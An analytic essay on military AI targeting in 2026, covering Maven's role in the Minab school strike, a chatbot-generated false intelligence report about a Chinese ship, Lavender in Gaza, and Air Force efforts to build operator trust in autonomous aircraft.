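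One reader of the blog wondered whether the participants had behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. The reader noted that the paper cites reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved suggestions from Lavender, a system that identified suspected fighters, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, an operator who was following orders could approve doubtful targets quickly without any automation bias.

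Reluctance may also protect fewer people than it seems to. Shereshevsky, who calls the experiment a single study with clear limitations, worries more about the number of targets. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human process finds 100 lawful targets in a year, and an AI system finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers approved 90 percent of the targets found by humans and, being wary, only half of those found by the machine, they would approve 90 strikes a year with the human process and 9,125 with the AI system.

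## Maven Smart System and the arguments among commanders in 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States began a war with Iran by hitting more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Its planners relied heavily on Maven Smart System, a targeting program made by the American software company Palantir. On the same day, two American missiles destroyed an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Politicians and officers then began arguing in public about how far to trust such programs, though the commanders who urged caution that year still wanted to use AI.

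### From sensor report to strike order

Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one screen, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). It then classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, does part of this work, ranking targets by importance and drafting a legal justification for each strike. Because people fire the weapons, Maven can fall outside Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons.

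Two Bloomberg stories, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), describe most of the path that a fixed target such as a building takes:

1. Intelligence analysts record the site in a database, with a note of what it is.
2. Staff feed that record into Maven, which combines more than 150 sources of data.
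3. Maven helps to produce a list of recommended targets. Targeteers, the staff who match targets to an operation's aims, work on the list.
4. If the commander asks for it, officials vet the list. They look at new images and at any disagreement over what a site is.
5. Lawyers review the proposed strikes.
6. The commander decides what to strike and in what order.
7. A crew launches the weapon.

During the vetting in step 4, somebody should check whether a site is still what the database lists. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, makes this vetting optional and makes commanders responsible for the decision to strike. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a war would be "unthinkable", and Central Command, which ran the war with Iran, did vet targets beforehand.

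The later steps all depend on the first. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on people entering changes by hand. In the mid-2010s some of its records on Syria were 10 or 20 years old, and an effort that began in 2017 to update several thousand targets in North Korea took more than a year. Congress's auditors judged MIDB "unable to meet current needs" in 2020. Its replacement is years late, so MIDB remains the official source for target lists and for no-strike lists, which name places forces must not hit.

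### Twenty people and two thousand

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps did much of the work of making Maven a tool soldiers would use. In 2020 it began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers used the software to find and strike targets and its developers changed it in response. Aegis and Patriot crews, by contrast, had mostly received their software too late to change much of it. General Erik Kurilla, who commanded the corps during the early exercises, later led Central Command from 2022 to 2025.

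The best-known claim about the result comes from a 2024 case study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Kahn and colleagues write that, according to the study, the corps needed only 20 people to perform about as well as the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 support staff. AP reports that the study found the corps aimed artillery "just as efficiently as the best unit in recent American history" with 2,000 fewer service members.

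Neither summary defines "efficiently". It could mean targets per hour, minutes per target or the share of shots that hit, and a small team might do well on one of these and badly on another. Kahn and colleagues also write that the corps cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. That factor may instead describe the reduction in people from 2,000 to 20.

Even with a clear measure, the comparison would unfairly favor the corps. The 2003 cell worked against a hiding enemy in wartime, while the corps developed its methods largely in exercises, where the organizers know what every target is. The count of 20 also leaves out others who contribute to the result, such as the analysts who maintain the databases and the engineers who keep the software running. Several former senior officers now work for Palantir, some at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa, where they help with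 that work.

The claim that a team of 20 can match the 2,000-person cell of 2003 is believable as a statement about labor, because much of the cell's work was moving information from one system to another, which software does well. It is weak evidence about judgment, because the smaller team can process a list as fast as the old cell without knowing as much about each item on it.

### Maven in the war with Iran

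Staff used to need hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. People involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that, before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. Military Times cites a Washington Post report that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours.

The military also used AI for simpler tasks. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told a congressional committee that his troops had used AI "bots" to produce lower-classification versions of top secret intelligence within seconds, to share with drone operators on the ground.

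Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, defended the use of AI by saying that it helped people get through vast quantities of data while humans kept the final say over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Nothing published contradicts his claim that humans made the final decisions, but there is a dispute about what they knew about the targets on their list.

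### What is known about Minab

The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The exact toll varies between sources, from 157 in a United Nations report to 168 in earlier figures from UN and Iranian officials. The Pentagon's inquiry remained unpublished in late October, so most of what the public knows about its findings comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. The main claims do not all rest on equally good evidence:

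| Claim | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The building had visibly been a school for years | Commercial satellite images and the school's own website | Established |
| American missiles hit it | Officials on the inquiry | Very likely, but Washington has not publicly accepted it |
| The database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility | Several groups of unnamed officials | Likely |
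| The site went through Maven and came out as a recommended target for the first day | People involved in the inquiry | Likely |
| Staff relied too much on Maven to catch old information | Officials on the inquiry | Their judgment, with the evidence unpublished |
| An AI system decided by itself to attack the school | None | Not established |
| Claude ranked this target or drafted its legal justification | Only Claude's general role in Maven | Not established |

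Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that UN investigators separately found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in another strike the same day. They held that the Americans had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would need, and the finding depends on this failure, regardless of the software the attackers used. President Trump has said that nobody may ever be able to say what happened.

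The site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to MIDB. Others reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

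Outdated intelligence, which officials often cite as the cause, explains only part of what happened. The New York Times reported that the targeting staff used images that nobody had updated for seven years, which would date them to about 2019. If so, the playground was already there when the satellite took the images. The label was out of date, and either nobody looked at the images behind it or nobody with the power to change the label did.

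Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones and has no inside knowledge of the strike, thought it was almost certainly a strike on given coordinates. They are right about where the false label came from. Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60 percent of the time, but that figure has little bearing on Minab because the site was already labeled when it entered the system.

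Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag old information or inconsistencies in the intelligence on a target, the officials told Bloomberg, which may help explain why people did not check it. It is unclear why staff expected this. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said users often come to think such tools do something different from what the contract provides.

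If the officials are right, this was an error of omission, a form of automation bias. The mistake is easy to make with a program like Maven because a screen that combines 150 sources gives the impression that a person or the software has compared them.

### Who had time to look

The order for an overwhelming attack on the first day left less time to settle the list of targets, and there were fewer people to do it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent. Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

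Suppose, for illustration, that checking one site for civilians takes two hours. Checking a thousand sites would take 2,000 hours, or about 17 days for ten people working 12 hours a day. One person working at that pace would need 167 days. Many real targets, such as missile launchers in the desert, would need no such check, so the actual workload was smaller. But one person could have checked only a fraction of the list in the final days before the attack.

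No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. The officials attributed this to the cuts and to a decision to leave the group out of planning. They did not know whether a review would have led to a warning. There would have been a good chance of one, since the teams' work includes mapping the civilians around a target and the school operated openly.

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some. In February, some staff had thought Maven did something like this.

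The new check should reduce errors, but it could also strengthen the habit behind the failure. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains ten outdated ones and the check catches eight. Of the 992 unflagged targets, 990 are sound. Staff will learn, correctly, that unflagged targets are almost always sound, and will probably examine them less closely, including the two that are outdated. Central Command would need to have staff check a random sample of unflagged targets, and have a person review any target with old images whether or not the software flags it.

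### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 18, 2026) reports that the military nearly acted on another false label during the war with Iran. That spring, an intelligence report circulated across the American forces that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Four people familiar with the episode described it to CNN. The Pentagon and the command where the information originated did not respond, so there is no official account.

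An analyst at Special Operations Command entered secret signals intelligence, public information and information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent it out. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that CNN also could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

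Troops were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air before anyone caught the error. Officials, whom the accounts do not name, took a closer look at the intelligence shortly before the operation, discovered that a chatbot had helped produce it, and called off the boarding. The reason they looked again is not public. It may have been a routine step before a risky operation, or one person's suspicion. Without knowing which, it is hard to judge whether the military would catch another such error.

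One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". That opinion assumes that the boarding would have gone ahead and that China would have responded with force. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* expected a boarding to cause a serious diplomatic incident, but judged that, because officials stopped in time, the mistake only wasted resources.

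The officers who first received the report did not know that a machine was involved, so they had no reason to distrust it. The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. If the analyst had presented the answer as a chatbot's, a reader would probably have asked to see the manifest. Because the report followed the standard format, the officers treated it as a trained analyst's conclusion.

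CNN's sources said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies and that no single set of guidelines governs how to use these tools or check their output. One source, quoted in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or fratricide as the use of AI in targeting grows.

### Hegseth's push and Bradley's caution

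Hegseth announced his AI strategy in January, before the war. He promised to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", and planned to give about three million military and civilian staff advanced AI tools at every level of classification. The department later reported that more than 1.3 million people had used its chatbot service, GenAI.mil, within five months, according to TechRadar's *‘It almost started a war’*. Hegseth has insisted that the Pentagon may use AI in any lawful way it chooses, a demand behind its public dispute with Anthropic. The argument for speed is that China and other rivals will not wait, and a staff that finds targets in minutes will beat one that takes hours.

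Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command, warned at a special forces conference in Tampa that troops "have to be very careful" about how they use AI in delivering lethal force, AP reported. He said he could imagine AI one day determining what to hit, but people would first need to be confident that it would deliver violence only where they intended.

This is a demanding condition, but Bradley was not rejecting the technology. His colleagues at the conference were keen to use it for other work. Sergeant Major Andrew Krogman, the command's senior enlisted member, wanted AI to take over administrative work, and Melissa Johnson, who runs the command's purchasing, wanted it to relieve people of mundane tasks without replacing their judgment. A Pentagon official, asked about Bradley's remarks, said the department was building tools to help troops find targets and strike them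 faster.

The case of the Chinese ship shows why it is hard to separate safe office uses from dangerous targeting uses. Summarizing a manifest and formatting a report are the kind of mundane tasks that Johnson had in mind, and the analyst worked for special operations. The risk came from what other people were going to do with the document.

Israeli officers had already argued over AI that chose targets for lethal force in Gaza, where Israel used two systems, Lavender and Gospel, to recommend targets. In 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender to the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine. One preferred its statistics to the judgment of soldiers who had just lost friends, while another felt that the human reviewer added nothing but a stamp of approval. The Israeli military answered that its analysts had to examine each target independently. The Washington Post later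 reported that senior officers had argued since before the war over whether the systems' recommendations got enough scrutiny. The officers were anonymous and described different units and periods, so both accounts of the reviewer's job may be accurate.

### The Air Force's worry about too little trust

The Air Force worries that airmen will not trust AI enough. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that the Air Force's plans depend on AI agents, programs that pursue a task without step-by-step direction, and that getting leaders and operators comfortable with them will take new doctrine, training and permissions. The most expensive test of that trust will be the collaborative combat aircraft, an uncrewed jet meant to fight alongside piloted ones. The Pentagon asked for nearly $1 billion to buy them in fiscal 2027, and the Air Force wants more than 150 by the end of the decade.

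In War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*, a test pilot who has flown with agents that follow no fixed script says one keystroke changed the job into something like a dog handler's. Pilots learn to treat a surprise from their aircraft as a malfunction and stop it, but such an agent may do something its supervisor did not expect and be right. An uncrewed wingman might save a pilot by distracting an enemy or cause a midair collision, and for the first seconds the supervisor may not be able to tell which.

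The test pilot wants a manual for supervising agents, one that would apply to any aircraft with the same software. It would grade each task by how hard it is for the agent, state the risk as a probability, and account for how much attention the operator can spare. The pilot argues that without such guidance, airmen will have no reason to trust the agents or take responsibility for what the agents do, and the Air Force will have spent billions on "just another drone".

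The proposal is sensible about attention, which most rules on human control ignore. Its weak point is the probability, because someone has to measure how often the agent fails at each task in conditions like those of a war, and an average may be of little use in judging the strange situation that caused the surprise. Telling pilots to judge surprises on their merits is also risky, because a pilot who has learned to wait and see may let a real fault run too long.

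In *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*, Stassis (2026) reports that Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the Air Force, thinks simulations and exercises will be key to building trust. They would help most if they included failures. An airman who has only seen the agent succeed in a simulator will trust it more but will have no better idea of when to intervene.

Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programs, suggested restricting the AI to narrow tasks. He argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that operators would then still have a fairly good intuition of what the answer should look like, so they could second-guess the machine.

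But the service's own experiments have produced more plans than an officer could review. Executive Gov's *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI* reports that in 2025 two AI systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 battle problems within an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent only 30 seconds on each would need 50 hours to read them all. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, welcomed the number because it gives commanders options to carry out several attacks at once. But a commander can't compare 300 plans, so a program will have to choose the few that the commander sees, and Cropsey's check would be needed for that choice.

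### Has doubt slowed anything?

In the 1960s some captains threatened to leave a computer switched off. No commander in these accounts proposed anything similar in 2026, and the Pentagon kept expanding its use of AI after both Minab and the Chinese ship. The Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy* calls for moving from "deliberate experimentation" to use across the service. There is little sign that doubt has slowed purchases or deployment.

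Distrust could still slow the use of these systems. The Air Force could buy 150 uncrewed jets and then find that pilots let them do very little, as the test pilot fears. Nobody will know until ordinary squadrons have had the jets for a while.

Doubt has had more effect on the conditions of use, although the changes are uneven and their causes are often unclear. Under an updated section of the targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, commands should set guidance for limiting civilian injuries and consider criteria for positively identifying a target. A Joint Staff spokesperson called it a "key update". The revision appeared within two months of the Minab strike, but doctrine usually takes longer to write, so the timing alone does not show that the strike prompted it. The revised doctrine also left vetting optional. In June the Pentagon introduced an effort to use AI agents to check targeting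 data, similar to an automatic comparison with public maps. Both Palantir's new function and the Pentagon's effort use more software to address a failure of reliance on software. That is reasonable where the old problem was a shortage of people to compare records, as long as the remaining people still check them.

In June, the Air Force issued a plan to teach its whole force basic AI literacy (Collins, 2026, *DAF Issues New Workforce Plan to Build AI-Ready Force*). Knowing how a language model works would have helped the analyst with the manifest. It would have helped the staff at Central Command less, because they needed to know that Maven did not check the age of its data.

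Permissions are changing mainly in aviation. Air Force headquarters is revising its flying rules to accommodate uncrewed aircraft that act on their own, and Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes for the collaborative combat aircraft. The test pilot complains that existing manuals and directives teach operators to approve or veto actions that follow from preset rules, which does little to prepare them for an agent without such rules. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of targeting decisions made with AI.

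Records have received the least attention. Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and buys the service's equipment, published a plan in November to enter each of its uses of AI in an Air Force registry called CLARA. Logging the uses is the first phase and takes about six months. Training and new tools come later, and the command must meet the criteria for each phase before moving to the next. Executive Gov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* describes the plan.

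A registry like this lets a general see which programs the command uses and for what purpose. It would not have helped the officers who read the report on the Chinese ship, because it lists kinds of use, not individual documents. To help them, the analyst would have had to mark the report as written with AI and attach the manifest. The Minab target needed a similar note, with the date of the last image and the name of the person who had looked at it.
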